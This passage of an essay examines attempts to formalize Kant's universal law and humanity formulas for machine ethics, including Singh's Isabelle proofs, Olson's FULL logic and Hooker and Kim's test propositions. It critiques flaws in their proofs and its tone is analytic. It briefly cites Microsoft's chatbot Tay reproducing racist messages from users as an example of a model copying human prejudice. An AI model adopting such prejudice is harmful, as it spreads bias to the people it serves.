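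| The maxim is effective for s | (s wills the maxim) ↔ G, in every world | The goal comes about if s wills the maxim, and not otherwise |
| The maxim is not universalizable for s | If everyone wills the maxim, it is not effective for s | The maxim stops working once everyone acts on it |
| The maxim is well-formed for s | ¬(C → G) ∧ ¬(C → A(s)), in every world | The circumstances do not already contain the goal or the act |

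Singh takes the three-part maxim from O'Neill and the idea of effectiveness from Korsgaard's practical reading. Singh then states the Formula of Universal Law as an axiom: for every maxim and every person, if the maxim is well-formed and not universalizable, it is forbidden.

The definition of willing does not include the goal, which matters only when the program tests whether the maxim is effective. Two people who do the same thing in the same circumstances therefore will each other's maxims, even if one acts from kindness and the other for money. Someone whose circumstances never arise also counts as willing the maxim, because "if C, then A" is true wherever C is false.

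A more serious problem is that only the act has a variable for a person. The circumstances and the goal are statements that are true or false at each world. Suppose C is "Anna is short of money", A(x) is "x makes a false promise", and G is "Anna gets a loan". The universalized maxim is then that whenever *Anna* is short of money, everyone makes a false promise, including the lenders. Kant asks about a world where everyone who is short of money makes a false promise, but these definitions cannot connect each person's act with that person's own need.

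Singh discovered that the axiom contradicts the rest of the logic unless maxims are required to be well-formed, a requirement that does not come from Kant. Singh's example of a badly formed maxim is "When I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast", which cannot guide anybody's action. A contradiction could arise if forbidding a maxim means making it obligatory not to will it. For example, a maxim might have an act nobody can avoid, such as being identical to oneself, and a goal nobody can reach. Everyone would will this maxim automatically, and it would never work, so the axiom would forbid it. People would then have a duty to avoid something unavoidable, which the logic's first condition excludes.

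Singh presents this discovery as evidence that automated ethics can help philosophers make progress. The software exposed a gap that careful readers of Kant had not discussed, but the definition that fills it causes other problems.

### The proof that lying is forbidden

The theorem about lying has five premises.

1. The maxim m consists of circumstances, an act and a goal.
2. It is well-formed for every person in every world.
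3. It is a maxim of lying, which means that the act requires knowingly saying something false, and the goal requires that someone believe it.
4. If everyone in a world falsely asserts a given statement, nobody there believes that statement.
5. The circumstances hold in every world.

Singh calls the fourth premise the convention of trust and regards it as uncontroversial. It covers only worlds where everyone tells the *same* lie. If Anna lies about her debts and Ben lies about his age, we cannot infer from the premise whether anyone believes them.

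The argument is supposed to run as follows. If everyone wills the maxim, then everyone tells the lie, because the circumstances hold. By the convention of trust, nobody believes it. The goal requires somebody to believe the lie, so the goal fails. The maxim is therefore ineffective when everyone wills it, so it is not universalizable and the axiom forbids it. This is a clear version of Korsgaard's argument that makes every factual assumption explicit.

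The printed proof takes a different route. It has three steps, and Isabelle requires each step to cite the facts on which it depends.

- If everyone wills the maxim, the goal fails in the maxim's circumstances. This step cites premises 1, 2 and 5.
- The maxim is not universalizable. This step cites premises 1 and 2.
- The maxim is forbidden. This step cites premise 2 and the axiom.

No step in the proof cites premise 3, that the maxim is about lying, or premise 4, the convention of trust, although the caption beside it says the proof relies on both. If a proof that lying is wrong never uses the fact that the maxim is about lying, the same steps should also prove that many other things are wrong.

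### Why the proof does not need any facts about lying

The definition of a well-formed maxim explains the result. Informally, it requires that the circumstances not contain the act or the goal. The formula is much stricter, because the code of Benzmüller and colleagues applies the connectives to each world separately. ¬(C → G) is true at a world only if the circumstances C are true there and the goal G is false. A well-formed maxim must meet this condition in *every* world, and also the same condition with the act in place of the goal.

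1. If a maxim is well-formed, its circumstances hold in every world, but the agent never performs the act in any world and the goal never comes about.
2. To will the maxim is to do A whenever C holds. C always holds and the agent never does A, so the agent does not will the maxim in any world.
3. There is therefore no world in which everyone wills it.
4. A maxim is not universalizable if it is ineffective whenever everyone wills it. Since everyone never does, this condition is trivially true, just as "all the unicorns in this room are asleep" is true of a room without unicorns.
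5. The axiom forbids the maxim.

As printed, the axiom forbids every well-formed maxim. If we replaced premise 3 with "m is a maxim of visiting sick friends to cheer them up" and left the rest unchanged, Isabelle would still accept the proof.

But hardly any real maxim is well-formed in this sense. Anna's false promise qualifies only if, in every possible world, she is short of money and never makes a false promise. Otherwise, the axiom does not apply to her maxim. The axiom therefore forbids too many well-formed maxims and leaves almost all ordinary ones without a verdict.

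The paper's experiments support this reading. Before adding the axiom, Singh used Nitpick, a tool that searches for counterexamples, to check whether the axiom already followed from Carmo and Jones's logic. It did not, because Nitpick found a counterexample with one world and one person. In that world, the maxim's circumstances are true, but its act and goal are false. The person does not will the maxim and the goal does not come about, so the maxim is *effective* by the printed definition. To be a counterexample to the axiom, the maxim must also count as not universalizable, and it can be both only because nobody wills it.

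The definition would be closer to its description in words if it required C → G to be false in at least one world, rather than in every world, and likewise for the act. A maxim would then be well-formed if its circumstances sometimes occur without the goal and sometimes without the act. Anna's maxim could pass, since she could be short of money without making a false promise. There could also be worlds in which everyone tells the lie, and the convention of trust would be needed to show that the goal fails there.

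With this change, the intended argument about lying appears to work, if we judge effectiveness separately in each world. Premise 5, which Singh describes as a technical detail, would also matter, because without it a world where the circumstances never arose would count as one where everyone wills the maxim, and the goal might well come about there. Someone would still have to check that the revised axiom is consistent with the rest of the logic, and define the circumstances separately for each person.

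### Jokes and the murderer at the door

Singh also applies the program to two cases in which Kant's ban on lying seems too strict. One is joking. People who tell tall stories knowingly say false things, so critics argue that Kant must condemn them. Korsgaard replies that jokes are meant to amuse, which does not depend on deceiving anybody. In the program, joking and lying are the same act with different goals, because the goal of a joke does not require anyone to believe it. Isabelle proves that joking is permissible.

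The other case is a famous problem for Kant. Bill, a murderer, knocks at your door and asks for Sara, who is hiding inside. May you tell him that she is out? If everyone lied to murderers, it seems, Bill would not believe you and would search the house anyway, so the lie would fail the practical test. *Kantian Maxims and Lying* explains that Korsgaard avoids this conclusion by assuming that Bill thinks you do not know what he is planning, since most murderers do not say that they are murderers. Bill would then have no reason to expect a lie from you, even if everyone lied to murderers they had recognized.

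Korsgaard limits this argument to murderers who hide their intentions. Singh reports that if a murderer announces them, Korsgaard thinks one should refuse to answer. Korsgaard also argues that the Formula of Humanity forbids the lie even where the Formula of Universal Law permits it, so the program reproduces at most half of her argument.

To formalize it, Singh supplies three common-sense premises. You can protect Sara only if Bill believes she is out. Nobody believes a statement they think is a lie. And if everyone acts on a maxim, anyone who thinks you are in the circumstances it covers will expect you to act on it. Singh considers the last premise the strongest assumption, since it assumes that people infer what everyone does from what they have seen many people do. Isabelle then proves that lying to Bill is permissible.

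Here again, the proofs cite fewer premises than the theorems contain.

| Theorem | Premises that the proof cites | Premises that it leaves unused | Does it use the axiom? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying is forbidden | The maxim has three parts, it is well-formed, and its circumstances always hold | What a lie is; the convention of trust | Yes |
| Joking is permissible | The maxim has three parts, it is well-formed, and it is a joke | The convention of trust; the circumstances always hold | No |
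| Lying to the murderer is permissible | The murderer's own maxim is well-formed; he is at the door in every world | All three common-sense premises; your maxim is well-formed | No |

In a comment on the last proof, Singh acknowledges that it does not use the common-sense premises and explains that they are too weak to produce a prohibition on lying to a liar. The verdict therefore does not depend on Korsgaard's reasoning about what Bill believes.

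### What does "permissible" show?

Failing to prove that an act is forbidden does not prove that it is permissible, just as premises too weak to prove that it will rain do not prove that it will stay dry. The axiom forbids maxims that are not universalizable, but it does not declare the others permissible. A designer could add a default rule that permits whatever the program cannot prove to be forbidden. Olson chose the opposite default, under which a maxim is impermissible unless the program can prove otherwise.

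Singh's theorems do not depend on any such default, because Isabelle proves the statement "this maxim is permissible". The meaning of that statement is less clear, because the paper defines "permissible" and "prohibited" only in words, as two of the three verdicts a maxim can receive. On the usual definition, a maxim is permissible if it is not forbidden. But both theorems assume that the maxim is well-formed, and the printed axiom forbids every well-formed maxim, so the joke and the lie to Bill would be both permissible and forbidden.

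If so, the premises of each theorem contradict the axiom, and a theorem with contradictory premises establishes no more than the proof that somebody must kill the boss. The joke's premises might even contradict one another. The premise that a joke's goal does not require belief could naturally be written as ¬(G → someone believes it), where G is the goal. This can be true at a world only if G is true there, but well-formedness makes G false everywhere. The murderer's premises may conflict in a similar way. If the act in his maxim were coming to the door, well-formedness would imply that he never comes, while another premise implies that he is there in every world. These are guesses, because the paper describes the formulas only in words, but they would explain how proofs about permission can succeed without the axiom.

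Singh checked for contradictions after adding the axiom. Nitpick found a model with one world and two people in which all the axioms are true, so the axioms are consistent. But the extra premises of a particular theorem could still contradict them. Benzmüller and Parent included the data protection premises in their check, so they found the contradiction before looking at any verdicts. The same check on the joke and murderer theorems would take little effort.

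### Eight tests

Singh drew up eight tests from moral intuition and the philosophical literature to measure how faithful the program is to Kant. Singh used them to compare three systems: Carmo and Jones's logic alone, that logic with Kroy's formula, and that logic with the new axiom.

| Test | Plain logic | Kroy | Singh |
|---|---|---|---|
| The universal law formula goes beyond the plain logic | fail | pass | pass |
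| What is obligatory for one person is obligatory for all | fail | pass | pass |
| Duties never contradict one another | fail | fail | pass |
| A duty to do A and a duty to do B amount to a duty to do both | fail | fail | pass |
| Acts that cannot be universalized are forbidden | fail | fail | pass |
| The system evaluates maxims instead of bare acts | fail | fail | pass |
| The system can forbid conventional acts, such as false promising | fail | fail | pass |
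| The system can forbid natural acts, such as murder | fail | fail | pass |
| **Total** | **0** | **2** | **8** |

Singh chose the tests and ran them repeatedly while writing the program. This is a common and sensible way to catch mistakes, but it makes a perfect score less impressive, because Singh could revise the program until it passed. The comparison is also a little lopsided. The plain logic fails the top test by definition, because that test requires a system to go beyond the plain logic. The test about maxims checks what kind of input a system accepts, which can be seen without running it.

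The two tests about combining duties overlap, because Singh proves that any system that passes the one about doing both A and B also rules out contradictory duties. It is hard to see how the new axiom makes the system pass either test. Carmo and Jones's logic combines duties only if they can be met together, so it allows someone to have both a duty to attend a meeting and a duty to stay away from it. The axiom as printed only adds prohibitions, which does not usually remove a conflict.

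The test about natural acts depends on a disputed argument as well as on logic. For the case of the crying child, Singh relies on the reply that the parent might not have survived childhood in the universalized world, so the verdict depends on how much that parent cried as a child. The printed axiom forbids the parent's maxim without this argument, as long as the maxim is well-formed.

The eight tests check whether a system forbids certain things, avoids conflicts or has the right structure, but none checks that it does not forbid a harmless act. A ninth test could check that the system does not forbid the maxim of visiting a sick friend to cheer them up. The plain logic and Kroy's formula would both pass, because neither forbids anything by itself. The axiom as printed would fail if the maxim were well-formed.

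## How does Olson's logic derive a duty from causes and purposes?

In April 2026 Taylor Olson, a computer scientist at the University of Iowa, published a logic that follows the same practical reading as Singh's program. Many systems in machine ethics start from a list of moral rules such as "do not harm". Olson objects that, under such a list, a surgeon who cuts into a willing patient does wrong unless somebody adds an exception. The list also covers only what people do, so it cannot distinguish reducing pollution out of duty from reducing it for publicity. Olson's Formula of the Universal Law Logic, or FULL, instead combines non-moral background facts with general rules about causing and willing things.

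### Describing a maxim

Olson's main example is Karli, who wants to travel but has no money. She considers asking her friend Jan for a loan and promising to repay it, with no intention of doing so.

| Formula | Reading |
|---|---|
| Does(karli, falsePromise(jan)) | Karli makes a false promise to Jan |
| Wills(karli, HasTravelMoney(karli)) | Karli wills that she have money to travel |
| Causes(p, q) | The act or omission p causes q |
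| For(p, q) | I will do p in order to achieve q |

A negation sign in front of Does turns an act into an omission, and omissions can be causes in FULL. Some philosophers dispute that omissions can be causes, but Olson points out that failing to help a drowning child clearly matters morally.

Karli's maxim is For(Does(karli, falsePromise(jan)), HasTravelMoney(karli)). It contains only an act and a purpose. Olson leaves out circumstances because people could use them to tailor a maxim. The operators for permissible, impermissible and obligatory apply only to maxims, not to acts alone. A maxim is impermissible if it is not permissible, and doing p for purpose q is obligatory if *omitting* p for purpose q is impermissible.

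Six rules give these formulas their meaning.

| Rule | If | Then |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | p causes q | q is true whenever p is |
| R2 | a person wills p | they do not will that p be false |
| R3 | p implies q | whoever wills p also wills q |
| R4 | a person wills anything | whatever willing requires is true; for example, they are alive |
| R5 | a person does p for q | they do p, and they will q |
| R6 | a person does p for q | p causes q |

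R6 is stricter than Olson's argument for it. Olson argues that rational agents who do something for a purpose must believe it is a means to that purpose. R6 requires that it actually be a means, so nobody in FULL can take useless pills to cure a cold.

### From Karli's maxim to a universal law

The universal law of a maxim says that whoever wills the purpose does the act. To construct it, FULL replaces the agent's name, and every other name in the purpose, with a variable that means "every". Names that appear only in the act become "some". Karli's maxim turns into

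∀x(Wills(x, HasTravelMoney(x)) → ∃y Does(x, falsePromise(y))).

In words, the law is that everyone who wills to have travel money makes a false promise to someone. Each person wills to have their own money, which Singh's definitions could not express.

The result depends on what the programmer writes as a name. Suppose Karli takes a flight in order to be in Paris. If "Paris" is a name, the law is that everyone who wants to be anywhere takes a flight, including people who want to be in their kitchen. If the programmer makes "is in Paris" a single predicate, the law covers only people who want to be in Paris.

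Under the central rule, a maxim is permissible exactly when no contradiction follows from the background facts and the assumptions that the agent wills the universal law and wills the maxim. Olson also treats a maxim as impermissible by default if FULL cannot prove it permissible.

### The false promise, line by line

Olson supplies three background facts for Karli's case.

- Someone other than Karli wills to have travel money.
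- A promise of repayment causes the person making it to have travel money only if the person receiving it believes it.
- People believe promises of repayment only if nobody makes a false one.

Olson defends the premise that someone else shares Karli's aim by saying that she can never be certain that nobody does. But the proof assumes that someone does, which is a stronger claim.

| Line | Statement | Reason |
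|---|---|---|
| 1 | Karli wills the universal law | Assumption |
| 2 | Karli wills that somebody make a false promise | Line 1, someone else wants travel money, R3 |
| 3 | Karli wills that nobody believe a promise of repayment | Line 2, belief requires that nobody make a false promise, R3 |
| 4 | Karli wills that no promise of repayment cause anyone to have travel money | Line 3, promises work only if people believe them, R3 |
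| 5 | Karli wills that her own false promise not cause her to have travel money | Line 4, a false promise is a promise |
| 6 | Karli does not will that her false promise cause her to have travel money | Line 5, R2 |
| 7 | Karli wills her maxim | Assumption |
| 8 | Karli wills that her false promise cause her to have travel money | Line 7, R6, R3 |
| 9 | Contradiction | Lines 6 and 8 |

The maxim is therefore impermissible. Line 5 needs a small correction, because FULL uses different terms for "promise" and "false promise", and a statement about one does not automatically cover the other. Stating the fact about belief for every kind of promise would fix this.

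A more serious problem is that the proof does not need the universal law. By R5 and R3, if Karli wills her maxim, she wills that she make a false promise to Jan. Under the background facts, a single false promise ends all belief in promises, so lines 3 to 6 follow from line 7 alone, and the maxim would fail even if nobody universalized it. A weaker premise would avoid this, for example that nobody believes these promises if *everyone* who wants travel money makes false ones. The proof would then depend on line 1, and Olson could drop the premise about another person.

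### Murder and refusing to help

In the murder case, Karli plans to kill Jan, the other candidate for a job, to be hired over Jan and be secure in the job. Because Jan and the job both appear in the purpose, the universal law covers every rival and every job. Under this law, anyone who wills to be hired over a rival and to be secure in the job murders that rival. Olson adds that such a murder achieves its purpose only if nobody murders the murderer, and that somebody wills to be hired over Karli for this job. If Karli wills the law, she wills that this person murder her, and therefore that killing Jan not get her a secure job, even though her maxim requires her to will that it does.

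This proof does need the universal law, because killing Jan does not by itself put Karli in danger. Karli's purpose must also mention Jan. If the purpose were only to have the job securely, Jan would appear only in the act, and the law would be that everyone who wants a secure job murders *someone*. It would not follow that anybody murders Karli, so the maxim would pass.

Karli's third maxim is to help nobody, in order to have time for leisure. The background facts are that everyone wills to have time for leisure, and that nobody is alive unless someone else helps them. Olson has in mind the care people need as infants and when ill. If Karli wills the universal law, she wills that nobody help her, and therefore that she not be alive. But her maxim includes willing leisure, and willing anything requires being alive. So if she wills her maxim, she also wills that she be alive.

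If Karli had resolved not to help Jan in particular, the substitution would have produced the milder law that everyone who wants leisure leaves *someone* unhelped, which even very generous people do. FULL would permit this single refusal, as it should if helping others is an imperfect duty.

### Do the two kinds of contradiction stay apart?

Olson defines a contradiction in conception as willing both that the act cause the purpose and that it not cause the purpose. The false promise and the murder both involve this kind of contradiction, which produces a perfect duty. In a contradiction in the will, the agent wills that something that willing requires to be true be both true and false. For example, when Karli refuses to help, she wills both that she be alive and that she not be. This kind of contradiction produces an imperfect duty.

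These two definitions do not formally separate the cases, because every impermissible maxim meets both. Both concern what follows from the background facts and the two assumptions of the test. FULL contains the ordinary rules of logic, under which a contradiction entails every statement. Once Karli's assumptions about the false promise conflict, they entail that she wills both to be alive and not to be alive.

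Sorting maxims by the proof that reveals the contradiction may not give each maxim a single classification, because a maxim may have several such proofs. If the background facts include that murder victims are not alive, the murder maxim also leads directly to a contradiction in the will. Olson notes that Barbara Herman classifies murder as a contradiction in the will.

In the case of refusing help, Kant thought that a world without help was conceivable, but Olson's background facts rule it out. If everyone wills leisure, everyone is alive, so somebody must be helping each of them. Under the universal law, nobody helps anyone. The law therefore contradicts the facts even without Karli's maxim, so the failure looks like a contradiction in conception. This is close to Candace Vogler's objection to Hobbes.

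### Willing everything that follows

R3 commits people to the side effects of what they will. Olson argues that an agent who is committed to achieving something must also be committed to what they know it entails. But a dentist who fills a tooth, knowing it will hurt, does not seem committed to the pain, and may work hard to reduce it. Under R3 the dentist wills the pain, and R2 then implies that the dentist does not will its absence. R3 also implies that a nurse who wills to treat Jan's wound wills that Jan have a wound.

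O'Neill's principle about foreseeable results is easier to accept because it requires the dentist to make sure that the pain is compatible with the aim of the treatment, rather than to will the pain.

The proofs' use of R3 causes a worse problem. The standard version of the rule, which PlanetMath's *syntactic properties of a normal modal logic* gives for necessity instead of willing, applies only when "p implies q" is a theorem and so holds whatever the facts are. Olson's proofs also apply R3 to implications that hold only because of the background facts, as in the step from line 1 to line 2 of the false-promise proof.

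*Does the deduction theorem fail for modal logic?* (Hakli and Negri, 2010) explains why logicians need a similar restriction on the rule that theorems are necessary. If the rule also applied to assumptions, we could assume that it is raining and infer that it is *necessarily* raining. FULL lacks such a restriction, which leads to a contradiction whenever somebody wills a purpose they have not yet achieved. Suppose Karli plans to take the train in order to be at work, and the background facts include that she is not there.

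1. "Karli is at work" is false, and in ordinary logic a false statement implies every statement, including its own negation.
2. By R3, if Karli wills to be at work, she also wills not to be at work.
3. R2 rules this out, so she cannot will to be at work.
4. Every maxim with that purpose therefore leads to a contradiction and is impermissible.

Karli may neither take the train nor avoid it in order to be at work. By Olson's definition of obligation, she therefore has both a duty to take it and a duty to avoid it for that purpose. Adding a time to the purpose, such as "at work by nine", would not solve the problem. If Ben wants to be at work by nine and drives, the universal law about taking the train is false, so Karli still cannot will it.

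One possible repair uses a distinction that Hakli and Negri attribute to the logician Melvin Fitting, between global premises, which hold in every world under consideration, and local premises, which may hold only in the actual one. R3 could use global facts, such as how trust depends on honesty, but not local ones, such as where Karli is this morning. Somebody would have to decide which facts are global, much as Rawls's agent at step 4 keeps the laws of nature while imagining that people behave differently.

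### Permission by absence of proof

Even with R3 repaired, permitting a maxim is harder than forbidding it. A machine can forbid a maxim once it finds a contradiction, and a systematic search will eventually find one if it exists. To permit the maxim, the machine has to show that there is no contradiction, and that search may never end. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can settle all such questions in first-order logic, which FULL contains. The consistency checks in Reiter's default logic have the same problem.

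A simpler language does not necessarily make a modal logic decidable. Ordinary first-order logic becomes decidable if formulas use only two variables, or only one-place predicates, which apply to one thing at a time. *Undecidability of first-order modal and intuitionistic logics with two variables* (Rybakov and Shkatov, 2017) proves that many first-order modal logics stay undecidable even with two variables and a single one-place predicate. One of them, QD, has a principle like R2.

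Rybakov and Shkatov report that these restricted languages become decidable if modal operators apply only to formulas with at most one free variable. Olson's law about murder exceeds that limit, because willing to be hired over a rival for a job needs variables for the person, the rival and the job. It would probably be more practical to fix a finite list of people and actions, so that "everyone" means everyone on the list.

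Without such a list, a programmer must decide what the machine should do after searching for an hour without finding a contradiction. If it permits the maxim, a slow computer may permit a murder that a faster one would forbid. If it forbids the maxim, it may forbid harmless acts because the search did not finish. Olson's default does not settle this, because it applies only when FULL cannot prove permission, and an unfinished search does not show that no proof exists.

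The default is also less cautious than it sounds. With no background facts, FULL permits Karli's murder maxim, because the maxim leads to no contradiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* explains that a travel agent can infer that there are no direct flights from Oshkosh to Minsk if the database lists none, because the agent assumes that the database is complete, but nobody has a comparably complete database of how people respond to one another's behaviour.

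Olson says that FULL would permit a surgeon to cut into a willing patient to save the patient's life, because no contradiction arises. Logicians usually show that statements don't contradict each other by describing a model, a possible situation in which all of them are true, but Olson leaves the model theory of FULL for later work. The patient's consent makes no difference to the result. Operating on people by force could still save their lives if every surgeon did it, so that maxim would pass too.

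The central rule is also circular, since what FULL can prove depends partly on what it cannot prove. Suppose the background facts include that Karli wills to read Jan's magazines only if this is not permissible. If the maxim is permissible, she does not will it, so the test's assumption that she does will it produces a contradiction, which makes the maxim not permissible. If it is not permissible, no contradiction arises, so it is permissible. Some rules in default logic have the same defect. Olson could avoid the circularity by excluding background facts about permissibility, which none of the three examples uses.

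### A duty to help others for the sake of leisure

Since Karli may not refuse all help in order to have leisure, Olson concludes that she must help somebody. But under the formula derived from the proof, she must help somebody *in order to have time for leisure*, because the definition of obligation reverses the act but keeps the purpose. Helping people out of kindness would not satisfy the formula, even though Olson wants machines to do the right thing for the right reasons.

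Olson also says that when there is a contradiction in the will, the agent must adopt the end that willing requires, which here is Karli's own survival. But Kant's duty is to make other people's ends one's own, which would need a different formula.

Helping people usually takes up free time. If it is a background fact that helping does not cause Karli to have leisure, R6 makes the maxim of helping in order to have leisure contradictory. FULL then forbids a maxim that it also makes obligatory. O'Neill's rules avoid this because they make a maxim obligatory only if it passes and its contrary fails, while Olson requires only that the contrary fail.

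Because of the same gap, the logic also derives duties from foolish plans. Taking useless pills to cure a cold breaks R6 and is therefore impermissible, so people have a duty to cure their colds by not taking the pills. Olson could prevent this by adding O'Neill's requirement that an obligatory maxim itself pass the test.

### Effectiveness without a definition

Singh calls a maxim effective when its goal comes about if and only if the agent wills the maxim. This is too strict, because a goal can have more than one cause. If Karli's grandmother would give her the travel money anyway, Karli's false promise is not effective by this definition, even in a world where Jan would believe it.

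Olson treats effectiveness as a consequence of what rational agents will, rather than defining it. This is closer to Korsgaard's own argument and explains what is wrong with a self-defeating maxim, whereas Singh's axiom only forbids such maxims.

However, FULL contains little about causation. Olson describes causal laws as defeasible (they can have exceptions), but under R1, if an act causes a result, the result follows whenever the act occurs, without exception. None of the three proofs uses R1. They would still work if "Causes" stood for some other relation, as long as R6 and the background facts used the same word. The person who writes the background facts therefore determines whether the proofs are about real causes.

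Olson's paper gives its proofs by hand and has no running program, while Singh ran every proof in Isabelle. Software would probably have caught some slips, such as a step in the murder proof that cites R5 but needs R6. The central rule would be hard to enter as an ordinary axiom because it refers to what FULL cannot prove. But a user could enter the other rules and the facts of a case, then use Isabelle to search for a contradiction. If those facts included Karli's lack of travel money, which is why she needs a loan, Isabelle could derive a contradiction from her maxim without using any facts about promises.

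## What other Kantian tests have been given to machines?

Singh and Olson both tried to derive verdicts entirely within a logic. John Hooker and Tae Wan Kim, at Carnegie Mellon University, use logic only to state precisely what must be true for an act to be ethical, and use evidence to find out whether it is true. Their 2018 paper, *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, offers this as an alternative to machines that learn from ethicists' intuitions, which often conflict. Hooker and Kim credit O'Neill with an excellent reconstruction of the reasoning behind their test, but replace the maxim with an "action plan", made up of an act and the agent's reasons for it.

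In their main example, a shopper steals a watch from an open case in a shop with no guards or cameras. The shopper's reasons are that they would like a new watch and that they can get away with stealing one. The reasons in an action plan must together be sufficient for the act, and each must be necessary. A plan is generalizable if the agent can rationally believe that their reasons would still hold, and that they could still act, even if everyone with the same reasons did the same. The shopper's plan fails because if everyone with these reasons stole watches, the shop would lock the watches up and nobody could get away with stealing one.

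Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, write the condition as

◇ₐP(∀x(C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a)).

| Symbols | Reading |
|---|---|
| C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x) | x regards the reasons C as justifying the act A |
| P(S) | S is physically possible (this P has nothing to do with permission) |
| ◇ₐS | the agent a can rationally believe S |

The formula has no separate place for purposes, so they count only if they appear among the reasons. Oddly, this means that a reckless thief's plan might pass the test even though a careful thief's plan fails. The careful shopper's plan fails because getting away with it is one of their reasons. A reckless shopper who doesn't mind being caught has only one reason, wanting the watch, and could still smash the glass and take it if everyone who wanted a watch stole one.

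Hooker and Kim also require a plan to be as general as the agent's real reasoning. Suppose an ambulance driver with no patient on board turns on the siren because they are late for an appointment with their boss. This happens so rarely that the driver could still get away with it if everybody did the same. But if the driver would also use the siren when late to collect their children, their real reason is that it is important to be on time. If all drivers acted on that reason, the city would crack down on them. The requirement has the same purpose as O'Neill's distinction between underlying principles and surface intentions.

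### How the evidence comes in

Kim and colleagues call the completed formula for a particular plan a test proposition. On ethical grounds, the act is permissible only if the proposition is true, and researchers find out whether it is true by observation. For the theft, they could ask shop owners how they would react if stealing became widespread. For a self-driving ambulance, machine learning could help establish whether other drivers would still give way if ambulances used their sirens on every trip.

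This division of labour is meant to stop a machine from inferring what people ought to do from what they actually do. A program trained on human behaviour may copy human prejudice, as Microsoft's chatbot Tay did in 2016 after users sent it racist messages. In the system Kim and colleagues propose, data about behaviour can change a verdict only by changing a factual premise.

Kim and colleagues borrow the notation of modal logic but deliberately define no rules of inference, so a theorem prover could not use their formula without changes. The formula's meaning also shifts between examples. It is physically possible that every customer steals and one careless shop still leaves its watches in the open, so on a strict reading the shopper's plan would pass. Kim and colleagues treat this as impossible, presumably because it is so unlikely. But when they discuss a driver who brakes hard for a pedestrian,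 they accept that the car behind might avoid a crash "even if this is improbable". A clearer test would be whether the agent's reasons would *probably* still hold, which is also something a survey of shop owners could show.

### McDonald's objection

In *AI, alignment, and the categorical imperative* (2022), the philosopher Fritz McDonald argues that machines cannot do what this approach requires. He says applying the formula would require a machine to judge what it is rational to believe and understand what people regard as justifying their acts. It would also have to imagine a world in which everyone acts on the same plan, which goes well beyond recognizing patterns in data.

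The best reply is that the machine doesn't have to do any of this. Hooker and Kim treat the programmer as the agent and ask which rules a programmer may ethically put into a machine. An engineer could test the rule about sirens once, before the ambulance leaves the factory, and the vehicle would only have to follow it. The objection about imagination is also weaker now that language models readily answer questions about what shops would do if every customer stole.

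McDonald also points out that the formula detects contradictions in conception but not in the will, and this criticism is harder to answer. A man who plans never to help anyone could carry out his plan in a world where nobody helps, so the plan is generalizable. Kim and colleagues can still condemn him, because they add a principle that requires agents to choose, from the acts that pass the other tests, the one with the greatest total benefit. But this turns Kant's imperfect duty to help into a strict one. The man must help whenever helping would do more good than the alternatives, with none of the latitude that O'Neill and Rawls leave him.

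A further principle forbids interfering with other people's ethical plans without their informed consent. This covers murder, so the generalization principle need not handle the natural acts that are a problem for the practical reading. McDonald tests all three principles at once with a case called Veer. Everyone in a future society owns a self-driving car and has agreed that, when a crash is unavoidable, a car may steer into pedestrians if there are fewer of them than people on board. The policy is generalizable, saves the most lives and has everyone's consent. McDonald still thinks it is wrong because it treats the pedestrians merely as a means. McDonald recommends Kant's Formula of Humanity but doubts that a program could apply it.

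### Never merely as a means

Lindner and Bentzen had already written such a program in 2018. They set aside the Formula of Universal Law because they thought formalizing it was still an open problem after Powers, and they took no position on how Kant's formulas relate to one another. They used the Formula of Humanity, which is about means and ends and so suited the causal models they were already using.

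To describe a situation, a programmer lists the available acts, their possible consequences, and equations that determine which consequences follow. The programmer also records the goals of each act, the people involved, and whether each act or consequence is good or bad for them. One event causes another if both happen and the second would not have happened without the first.

| Term | Definition |
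|---|---|
| Someone is treated as an end | At least one goal of the act affects them well, and no goal affects them badly |
| Someone is treated as a means (reading 1) | The act, or something it causes, affects them and helps cause a goal |
| Someone is treated as a means (reading 2) | The act, or something it causes, affects them |
| The act is permitted | Everyone treated as a means is also treated as an end |

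In their version of the false promise, Bob borrows 100 dollars from Alice to keep the money forever. Borrowing affects Alice badly and causes Bob to achieve his goal, so he treats her as a means on both readings. He does not treat her as an end, because his goal does her no good. The program therefore forbids the act. It would also forbid surgeons from killing passers-by for their organs, an act the practical reading allows.

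However, the model does not represent promises or lies. Suppose Bob lies to Alice to get her to see a doctor, with the goal of helping her recover. Because this goal affects her positively, the program permits the lie. Many Kantians would object that Bob has still bypassed Alice's judgment.

The program also forbids some acts of kindness. If Bob gives Alice flowers only because her delight will please Celia, he uses Alice as a means without making her happiness a goal. Lindner and Bentzen accept this result and add that a taxi passenger must include the driver's earnings among their goals, which seems a lot to ask.

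The two readings of "means" give different results when a runaway tram is heading towards five people and someone can pull a lever to divert it onto a track with one. Lindner and Bentzen explain that reading 1 permits pulling the lever, because the one person's death does not help to save the five, while reading 2 forbids it. They let the programmer choose between the readings.

The programmer's description matters as much as this choice. In Lindner and Bentzen's model of the tram, the one person is affected badly by failing to survive. If the programmer had recorded that *pulling the lever* affects this person badly, reading 1 would also forbid pulling it, since doing so saves the five. Lindner and Bentzen describe the false promise this way, attaching the harm to the act of borrowing. The verdict on Veer would also depend on where the programmer attaches the harm.

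The definitions permit refusing to help, because if Bob lets Alice drown, he does not use her for anything. Lindner and Bentzen therefore add a rule that, among permitted acts, an agent should choose one whose goals benefit the most people. They could not find a way to condemn wasting one's talent, because Bob benefits from being lazy as well as from becoming an artist.

This system has no equivalent of the universalized world in O'Neill's and Rawls's tests. The program examines one act in one situation, and its verdict does not depend on whether anyone else acts that way.

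### What if everyone felt free to do that?

Psychologists have studied a more familiar use of universalization. People often criticize an act by asking what would happen if everybody did it, even when they know that one more person will make no difference. *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2020) presents a mathematical model of this reasoning and tests it on "threshold problems", in which an act harms no one if a few people do it but harms everyone if many do.

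They point out that the question cannot be taken literally, because society would collapse if everyone became a dentist, yet there is nothing wrong with being one. People seem to ask instead what would happen if everyone *felt free* to do it. Most people already feel free to become dentists, and few want to.

The model therefore counts the people who would act if they felt free to, written nᵢ. If U(n) is the total benefit when n people act, the probability that someone judges the act acceptable is

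1 / (1 + e^(τ(U(0) − U(nᵢ)) + β)).

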